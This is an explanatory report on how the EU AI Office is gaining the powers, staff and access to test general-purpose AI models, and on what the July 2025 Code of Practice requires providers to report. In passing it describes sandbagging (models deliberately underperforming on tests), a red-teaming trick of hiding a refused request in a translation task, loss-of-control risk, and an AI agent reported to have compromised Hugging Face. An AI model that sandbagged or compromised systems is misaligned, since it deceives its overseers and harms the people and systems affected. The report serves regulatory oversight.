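# How the EU AI Office is building the means to test general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

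## What the AI Act lets the AI Office test, and what independent testing requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. National authorities enforce most of its rules on AI products. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, including the most capable ones behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had the power to demand information from the companies that develop these models and to test the models itself, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. How much the Office can test for itself, rather than rely on what the companies tell it, depends on staff, access and equipment as much as on the law.

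The European Commission (2024) created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024 and placed it inside its digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). The Office is not a separate agency and works under DG CNECT's annual management plan. The Commission itself appoints outside experts and imposes fines. In the decision's preamble, the Commission foresaw a "key role in investigations and testing" for the Office.

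The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units and two advisers. Judging by their names, four of the AI Office's units exist mainly to promote or apply AI (in robotics, innovation policy, "societal good" and health). The other two handle testing and enforcement separately. The AI Safety unit (A3) oversees the evaluation and testing of general-purpose models, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024). The Regulation and Compliance unit is responsible for investigations and sanctions, according to *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* by the law firm Soulier Avocats.

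### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the text reproduced by the online law library SpringLex. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become what the Act calls an AI system. One model may be part of many systems. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models allows for exceptions, both among models that meet these criteria and among those that don't.

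Within this group, the Act places safety-testing duties only on providers of models with systemic risk. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale to everything built on the model.

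Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which technical tools and benchmarks should establish, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes these capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. Because this threshold measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do, it will sometimes misclassify models. The Commission can therefore change the threshold, and can designate a model below it on criteria that, the Commission notes, include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

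The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name, does the counting. It must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. It may argue in the same notification that the model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The AI Office would already need its own test results to judge such an argument on anything but the provider's evidence.

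### What providers must do, and since when

Article 55 sets out extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. As the European Commission restates them, a provider must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and misuse. It can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

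Under the AI Act, the company that wants to sell a model does the first round of testing, and the AI Office checks afterwards.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the EU market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Until then, the Office could engage with providers informally but could not compel them (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change.

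### The powers, in the order a case would use them

A case can start with monitoring under Article 89. The AI Office checks whether providers comply, and businesses that build a provider's model into their own products may lodge complaints against that provider. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that a complaint settles nothing by itself but can supply the facts for an inquiry. Articles 89, 92 and 93 are also part of the legal basis for buying outside technical help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

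The next step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission may ask for the documentation that the provider already had to draw up, or for any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request. The Office first used its Article 91 power in August 2026. A request can produce a lot of information, but all of it comes from the provider. The safeguard against false or selective answers is the threat of a fine, which works only if someone can detect them.

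The power to evaluate models under Article 92 could free the Office from this dependence. The text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page allows an evaluation either to assess whether the provider complies, where the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It permits an investigation of systemic risks "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, the Act's group of independent experts, so the Office can also act without one. This second ground does not require a failed request for information either. Christoph describes a stricter process, presenting the powers as a graduated sequence and tying the risk ground to an alert. The Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but does not need its consent.

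The AI Office's own staff may carry out the evaluation, or the Commission may appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves took effect. The Commission can choose experts from a standing list, take members of the scientific panel directly, or hire through public procurement. In judging independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract between the expert and any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. As the rules are worded, such a contract counts against an expert but does not disqualify them. The Commission may need that flexibility, because firms with experience of testing frontier models have probably gained some of it by working for the developers. Experts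 must also maintain adequate security protocols, and a provider may object to an expert in writing.

The only means of access that Article 92 mentions are application programming interfaces (APIs, which let a customer's software send text to a model and receive its answers) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation goes much further. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. The Commission may also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, the means to inspect and change the system's state during a session, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds for access. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, since a provider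 that sees the questions can prepare its next model for them.

Evaluation findings have legal consequences under Article 93. The Commission may request measures to comply with the general duties on documentation and representation, and it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request measures to mitigate a risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has first given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. Concerns based only on a provider's own report do not meet this condition. If the Office cannot evaluate models, or cannot do it well, the Commission loses the most proportionate remedy in the chapter and must either rely on commitments the provider offers or take the much more severe step of restricting the model.

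As a last step, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act's rules, gives a wrong answer or none to a request for information, ignores a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Article 101 has no lower ceiling for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. The often-quoted ceiling of 7% or €35 million applies instead to prohibited practices such as social scoring, as the table of fines in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce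 or increase the fine.

### Before a model reaches the market

A provider does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and the privacy association IAPP concludes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On this reading, the AI Office can begin an evaluation under Article 92 on the day of release at the earliest.

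A provider's duties can begin before it releases a model to the public. The duty to notify can arise during training, as soon as the provider knows that its model will pass 10^25 operations. If the Commission rejects a provider's argument against classification, its *General FAQ* dates the provider's duties from the moment the model meets the threshold, which also happens during training. "Placing on the market" also covers more than public release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for a provider that uses a model in its own system for purely internal purposes, but excludes models with systemic risk from that exception. A company that uses such a model internally, months before customers can, may therefore have already placed it on the market. These are the Commission's interpretations, and only the Court of Justice can interpret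 the Act authoritatively.

The Commission has one power to stop a release. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including measures that keep a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* infringement. Before release, the grounds for such an order would most likely come from the provider's own notification and reports. Our best guess is that the Office will normally hear about a model before release but can insist on testing it only afterwards.

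### How testers find out what a model can do

An evaluation is any test of what a model can do or tends to do. A simple one might be a few hundred questions on laboratory virology with known answers. A harder one gives the model tools in a simulated company network and records whether it reaches a protected server.

Either can mislead if the tester gets less out of the model than a determined user would. Elicitation means closing that gap by prompting the model, giving it tools or training it further. A model that fails a hacking exercise when prompted once in a chat window may well succeed with a command line and fifty attempts. If the model refuses the task, the tester has measured its safeguards and learned little about its ability, and needs either a version without the safeguards or the weights to train them away. With ordinary customer access, it is therefore hard to tell whether a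 low score reflects the model's inability or poor elicitation.

Red-teaming tests the safeguards themselves. People or programs try to make the model behave harmfully, for instance by placing a request it would normally refuse inside a translation exercise. The adversarial testing in Article 55 is a form of red-teaming.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, as a stand-in for a dangerous one, and let one group use the model while the other has only a search engine. The uplift is the difference in the groups' success. Such studies are slow and expensive because they need participants, a laboratory and often weeks of time, but they come closer than any question set to showing whether a model increases real-world danger.

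### What a regulator needs in order to test for itself

Legal authority is the first of five requirements for independent testing. The AI Office has largely had it since August 2026, except for the gap before release that we have just described.

Independent testing also needs skilled staff to do the elicitation and to recognise weak tests in providers' reports. Contractors can do part of this work, but officials who could not have run a test themselves will struggle to specify one or dispute its result. In May 2026, Christoph called the responsible unit small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators "thinner still".

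The access evaluators need depends on what they are testing. They can put a set of virology questions to a model through an API, but to find out what it can do with its safeguards removed, they need the provider's cooperation or the model's weights. The right to demand these helps only if the Commission is willing to use it.

The AI Office also needs its own tests, and its listed tasks include developing tools and benchmarks. A model's training data may include public question sets, and rerunning the provider's tests mostly confirms that the provider ran them correctly.

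Independent testing also needs computing infrastructure. Running a frontier model from its weights takes a cluster of specialised chips and storage secure enough for one of the company's most valuable files. Long tests in which the model uses tools also need environments isolated from the open internet. A regulator without this infrastructure has to test on the provider's machines, at the speed and under the conditions the provider sets. The Commission's rules on throughput and logging would matter most in that situation.

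## Hiring the AI Safety unit, 2024 to January 2026

When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission promised 80 additional staff to implement it, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the Act. On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced an AI Office of 140 people, including the 80 or so it still had to recruit, as *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (Kroet, 2024) reported. The Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that all of the "more than 140" staff were expected to be there when the Office started work on 16 June. That can't have been right, since more than half of them had not yet been hired.

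Both totals are for the whole Office, which also funds robotics research and promotes AI in industry. Voss complained that the Commission had promised the new posts for the AI Act but was spreading them over tasks such as international coordination and "AI for societal good". In December 2024 he counted around 85 staff in the Office, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act. The 30 presumably included lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit (A2), so the AI Safety unit (A3) must have been smaller.

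The whole Office had about 100 staff in May 2025, according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025). By that autumn it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer. Figures for the AI Safety unit alone date from 2026. The Commission put the unit at over 40 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and Politico put it at 37. This suggests that at most about a third of the 125 staff were able to test AI models.

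### From the call to the contract

The AI Office hires its technology specialists as contract agents, who work on limited contracts at fixed pay grades, outside the permanent civil service. The Commission opened its first two calls on 7 March 2024, one for technology specialists and one for administrative assistants, according to era.gv.at's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). For the specialist posts, it sought research scientists, software and data engineers, hardware specialists and other people with proven technical experience in AI. Applicants had until 27 March to respond.

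The technical requirements were modest. Candidates needed a master's degree in a relevant field and one year of technical work, according to *The AI Office is hiring*, a guide to the call on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that the Future of Life Institute maintains. Experience in evaluating models or red-teaming was an advantage but not required. Candidates also had to be EU citizens with a working knowledge of two EU languages.

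An applicant has to submit one form to DG CNECT and another to the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which keeps a database of candidates for contract posts. DG CNECT stores the expressions of interest and looks through them when it has a post to fill. It may then invite the "best matches" to a computer-based test, an interview or both, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024).

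The test covers verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, according to EPSO. It has no questions on AI, but every candidate must pass it to get a contract. Results take about a month and remain valid for ten years, according to slides for applicants to the selection procedure, CAST (differdange.lu, *CAST Your Way into the EU*, 2026). The hiring unit then interviews the candidate. The European Commission warned applicants in *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) that passing the test does not guarantee a post.

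Specialists hired for the unit join Function Group IV, the highest of the four groups for contract staff. Their first contract lasts one year, so someone who gives up a permanent job to move to Brussels initially has only a year of security. The Commission can extend the contract to a total of six years, but even a recruit who does well cannot stay on it longer. By then, they would know the providers and their models better than almost anyone else in the Commission.

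The grade also fixes the pay. Under the March 2024 call, a specialist with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner and no children would take home about €4,180 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. With more than five years' experience, the same person would get about €4,670, and with two children under six as well, about €6,170. The two children therefore add about three times as much as the extra experience. The Office has almost no way to offer more money to a particular expert, though the scale may be a reasonable way to pay a civil service.

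### Where time and candidates are lost

The Commission expected to interview technology specialists between late spring and autumn 2024. In December 2024, it was still recruiting from the call it had issued nine months earlier, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). It planned a faster process for the legal officers it sought that month, with applications due by 15 January 2025, interviews early in the year and the first contracts from spring. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. People who can test frontier models are likely to have other offers, so a slow procedure probably loses more of them than it would lawyers or administrators.

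Pay is the obstacle people mention most. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that recent postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries would count as good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave the Commission little room to raise an offer. In 2026, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said more money would help, but the Office also needed secure contracts and more direct lines of communication, according to Politico, as relayed by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026).

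Pay is not the only obstacle to hiring. No government matches what the AI companies offer, yet the UK has built a large technical team. Some researchers will accept much less for work they think important, and the Office can offer them something unusual, which artificialintelligenceact.eu advertised as "real regulatory enforcement powers not dependent on the grace of private corporations". A one-year contract and a wait of several months may deter people attracted by those powers more than a salary that is good but far below what the companies pay.

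The citizenship condition excludes many candidates regardless of pay. Transformer describes it as a requirement for everyone in the Commission, which slightly overstates the rule. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist, and defended the choice by noting that EU rules allow institutions to employ non-EU staff under certain conditions. She withdrew after a political backlash that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, joined, as Kroet recalls. But the Commission required EU citizenship for the AI Office's contract posts in both March and December 2024. Since Brexit, that requirement also excludes British researchers.

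Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the remaining pool is small. According to Pal, sought-after European AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay, and those who stay in Europe tend to choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. Baneth described the same difficulty in recruiting, since the Office needs people with very narrow expertise who are also EU citizens and willing to live in Brussels.

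The effect of national balance on hiring is harder to establish. Transformer reports that pressure to represent all 27 nationalities has slowed hiring. Baneth doubted that any hard rule existed and thought an "implicit political desire" for a diverse staff was much more likely. In August 2025, the European Commission (2025) advertised for an administrative agent in the AI Safety unit, and the notice mentions a list of under-represented member states, so the Commission does track nationality. But the list does not amount to a quota, and a junior administrative post is weak evidence of how the unit chooses its researchers.

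### Who came and who left

The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in its first two hiring rounds, in March and July 2024, according to Transformer. They joined the Office as a whole, but most probably went to the AI Safety unit, because the March call was about supervising general-purpose models. The July round was probably the one in which the European Commission (2024) asked national governments to lend it six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists, each for one year with possible extensions.

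A seconded expert remains employed by a national administration, so the Office can get skills that its own pay scale might not attract. Luca Massarelli is an example. The *Speaker profile* on internetforum.eu describes a background in academic research and national cyber defence, and his work at the Office focuses on the cybersecurity of general-purpose models. But secondments end, and the expert may take the expertise back to the national administration.

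The first member of the AI Safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and RAND, an American policy research organisation. Simon Möller came from Google in Zürich. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to CPDP's *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, she has a background in biology, worked at the institute on the convergence of AI and the life sciences, and has the title Lead of AI Safety in Brussels. Wout Schellaert, who did safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined in early 2025.

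These are strong appointments for a regulator. Between them, the known recruits have worked at a developer, as an outside tester for a developer, and at the government institute with perhaps the most experience of such testing. They should be able to tell when a provider has tested its model badly. But the Commission does not publish the names of junior staff, and the few recruits whose names are public are probably not representative, because conference speakers and people whom journalists notice tend to be more senior.

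The AI Office also has to keep such people. At least two of its members moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. That is a small share of an office of 125, but if both were technology specialists, they amount to about one in fourteen of the 27 the Commission had recruited. Schellaert, who confirmed his departure to Politico, had also left by the summer of 2026, after a year and a half at most.

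### Eighteen months without a head of unit

The Commission filled the leading posts of the other units in spring 2024, mostly with people who already worked on AI policy. Kilian Gross, for instance, who had coordinated AI policy in DG CNECT, took over Regulation and Compliance. By 17 June only two posts were empty, head of the AI Safety unit and lead scientific adviser, which were the two with most influence over how the Office would test models. Agence Europe expected no announcements before the summer (*Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office*, 2024).

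Table.Media repeated a report by the news service Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, would head the AI Safety unit, but he did not take up the post. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office and a Commission official since 1997, ran the unit alongside her other duties until the end of 2025.

The unit had no permanent head while it recruited its first specialists, oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice and prepared to buy outside expertise. The Commission missed the Code's deadline of 2 May 2025 and published it in July because participants had asked for longer consultations, an official told Kroet. The vacancy is more likely to have hurt recruitment than to have caused such delays, since a candidate with several offers would want to know who their manager was going to be.

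The Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse to head the unit in December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Politico dates the appointment to January 2026, which may be when he started. Delescluse is a career official who has spent two decades in digital policy, including work on telecommunications, mobile roaming charges and distributing EU technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience from the Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris but no specific experience in AI safety, according to Politico, as reported by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος and the Croatian news site tportal.

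Petropoulos and Reddel had made the case against such a choice about a hundred days after the Office started. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* argued that the scientific adviser's post should not go to an insider. They reasoned that the Office could judge systemic risks only with staff from highly competitive fields, and that such people would not join an institution without a well-qualified scientific leader. They thought it very unlikely that the EU institutions already employed anyone suitable. The UK and US institutes had recruited senior staff from AI companies, and the US institute had made Paul Christiano, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, its head of AI safety. The argument also applies to a head of unit, who has at least as much say as the adviser in whom the unit hires.

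There is also a reasonable case for appointing Delescluse. The head of a Commission unit spends much of their time obtaining posts and money, getting decisions through the Commission's procedures and dealing with companies that have large legal teams. A newcomer from research might take a year to learn this, and the unit had only seven months before its enforcement powers began. Someone from a leading AI company would also have had to stay out of cases about a former employer. Delescluse also had technical leads such as Möller under him. The choice looks defensible if those leads have real influence over which tests the unit runs and whom it recruits, but much less so otherwise.

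At a London event in early 2026 organised by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, Delescluse said that his unit could press companies to use state-of-the-art methods when they evaluate their models and assess the risks. He said it could then use its formal powers if necessary, including access to the models. By this account, the unit's ordinary work is to make providers test well, and it tests models itself when that fails.

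### The search for a scientific adviser

The lead scientific adviser's job is to direct the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose models, especially to testing them. The Commission first looked among its own staff, MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported. It opened the search to outsiders after finding nobody suitable in the EU institutions, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel had predicted this, and the internal search delayed the Office by several months.

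The external vacancy was open in November and December 2024 and drew dozens of applications. Kroet reported in May 2025 that the Commission had still not chosen anyone and had said it would prefer a candidate from a European country. The Scott Morton affair may have contributed to this preference, although the adviser has much less power over American companies than the chief competition economist does. The post was still empty when Delescluse got his in December 2025.

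The Commission has since filled the post of lead scientific adviser with Alessandro Abate, Professor of Verification and Control at the University of Oxford, according to the university's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He joins as the EU starts to enforce the Act. That puts the appointment in 2026, around two years after the Office opened. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* also lists him among the panel's experts, as an Italian member.

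Abate is the kind of outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel wanted, although not from an AI company. He researches the verification and control of stochastic systems, which roughly means showing, mathematically where possible, that a system with random behaviour stays within set limits. This demanding standard of evidence is useful to a regulator, but elicitation is more experimental, and the Office will still depend on its specialists and contractors for it. Abate also arrived too late to shape the early recruitment, which was the main reason for wanting an adviser quickly.

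### Why the UK institute grew faster

The UK's institute, founded in 2023, had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The whole AI Office had about half as many staff at that time and had recruited 27 technology specialists. The institute started with £100 million (about $135 million), compared with €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the AI Office. Transformer takes both sums from the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Petropoulos and Reddel work.

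Comparing total staff overstates the AI Office's relative capacity, because nearly all of the UK institute's staff work on advanced AI and only some of the Office's do. In December 2024, Voss instead compared the staff working on AI oversight, 150 or more at the institute and about 30 in Brussels, and concluded that the UK had five times the EU's capacity. This comparison is fairer to the UK, although the institute has no law to enforce and its staff do a different job.

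The UK institute could grow faster partly because it has no law to enforce. An enforcement body needs lawyers and case handlers as well as scientists, and its decisions have to survive a challenge in court. For this reason, the AI Office used its December 2024 hiring round to recruit legal and policy officers. The UK institute could use a much larger share of its posts for research. It could also recruit more easily from AI companies because it does not decide whether to fine them. In less than three months, it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to Petropoulos and Reddel.

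But most of the difference probably comes from choices that have little to do with enforcement. The institute can employ people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and it can pay more than usual civil service rates. The government set it up to avoid much of the ordinary bureaucracy, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to "great startups within government". Its early hires included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leung became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI Office gives researchers a reasoning test and a first contract of only one year because it is part of the Commission and hires under the Commission's rules, not because it can fine companies.

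In December 2024 Voss called for the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit to have more than 200 staff between them by the end of 2025, with most working on the most advanced models. He took the figure from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who had promised 200 people by the same date for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

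The Commission did not adopt his figure. In its recruitment call that month, it expected the whole Office to have about 140 staff by the end of 2025, and Kroet reported the same target five months later. Even the 160 or so staff that the Office was planning for by the autumn, across all its units, would have been fewer than Voss wanted for two of them.

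## What providers must report under the Code of Practice of July 2025

The AI Safety unit is too small to test every leading model, so most of what it knows about a model comes from the company that built it. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out what that company should find out about its model and how much of this it should share with the AI Office. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter, which contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments, applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, only 5 to 15 companies worldwide have such models.

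Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the chapter. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states more cautiously that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Office can therefore conclude that a provider has broken the Act even if it followed the Code.

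### From the list of risks to the decision to release

A provider that has signed the chapter and is training a new model needs a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it assesses risks and which risks it accepts. The provider must complete the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of completion, so it should know how the provider intends to judge the model no later than about a week before release.

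During training, the provider runs lighter tests at points it has chosen itself, for instance whenever the model has used a certain amount of computing power. The full assessment has to come before release. It starts with a list of risks, and four of them are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks
- humans losing control of the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
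- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The provider must also consider other risks, such as those to privacy or public mental health, but it decides for itself whether its model poses them on a systemic scale. For each risk on the list, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

The provider then evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a word such as "moderate", so the Office may struggle to compare two providers. The rules for the tests are stricter. The provider must use at least state-of-the-art methods and include open-ended testing, which might turn up behaviour nobody thought to look for. It must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in its own scenarios could, and with tools that match those the model will have in real products.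 It must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

The chapter suggests a doctorate or three years of relevant work as a qualification for testers, which is more than the AI Office asked of its own technology specialists in 2024. It also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Finally, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. It compares the results with risk tiers that it defined in its Framework, mostly in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's abilities or its safeguards fail. If a risk is too high, the provider must hold back or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

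### What the Model Report contains and when it arrives

In its Model Report to the AI Office, the provider must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe the model, its training, its safeguards, its protection against theft and the plans for developing it over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

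The test evidence is the most useful part of the report for a regulator. The provider must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. Where possible, it must compare the model's scores with those of people. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks, so that officials can see what the model did rather than rely on scores alone.

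| What the provider sends | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of completion, which must come at least two weeks before release |
| Model Report | By the time the provider places the model on the market |
| Delayed Model Report | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of completion; at least every six months for the provider's most capable models |
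| First report on a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |

A provider may use the 15-business-day delay only if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the provider's reasons for releasing the model and any news that changes the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results. Customers could therefore be using a model for up to three weeks before the Office sees the evidence for the provider's conclusion. The provider may redact the Model Report only if national security law requires it. That exception could matter most for CBRN tests, since some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

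The six-monthly update isn't necessary if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the provider can show that it is no riskier than an older, safe model. Outside this schedule, a provider that deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its original justification must complete a new assessment and update the report before the change reaches customers. It must also update the report when better testing methods suggest that the old assessment was materially wrong. This clause could help the Office if it has good tests of its own, because a provider would find it hard to leave its report unchanged after the Office had found an ability the provider missed.

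Incident reports also give the Office information that depends less on the provider's choice of tests. Providers must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, the shortest deadline, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised the AI development platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The five-day deadline appears to apply to that incident.

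### Evaluators that the provider engages

The chapter normally requires the provider to have independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the provider's own tests. The provider finds and appoints these evaluators without needing the Office's approval, and explains its choice in the Model Report. They need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate security. They are separate from the evaluators whom the Commission pays under its own contracts.

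The chapter does not specify who pays the evaluator's fee. In practice the provider will almost always pay, as it appoints the evaluator and must also supply computing power and engineering support. An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and is free to reach its own conclusions. A firm with many clients could presumably take the fee and still qualify, but a small laboratory that lives on one contract probably could not.

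Providers must give evaluators "adequate" access, information and time, by the same standard as for their own testing teams. Where appropriate, this access covers signals from inside the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The 20-business-day guideline also applies to evaluators. The provider may not store or analyse their test questions or the model's answers without their express permission.

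An earlier draft required "non-restrictive" access and six-monthly reports on whether providers were following their Frameworks. The final text requires "adequate" access and only a yearly assessment of whether providers are following their Frameworks. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German Bundestag's lobby register, opposed both of the earlier requirements. On access, it argued that providers usually admit selected assessors only under strict security and confidentiality rules. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse for not upholding the Code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*.

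The duty to engage evaluators has two exceptions. One is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use it for a given risk, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The reference can be a model that has already been through the full process, or one that was on the market before the Code came out and gives no reasonable grounds for concern, even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code.

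Under this exception, the provider makes the safety comparison itself and only has to justify it in the Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) therefore overstates the standard of proof when it summarises the exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". Still, the exception should rarely cover a new flagship model, because companies build each one to beat the benchmark scores of the last.

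The other exception applies when the provider can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exception is reasonable while so few firms can do this work, but a provider could use it to avoid external evaluation by offering terms that attract few applicants. The Office should probably ask to see the call and the replies.

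The provider must attach evaluators' available reports to the Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract could therefore keep some findings from the Office, at least until the Office formally asks for them.

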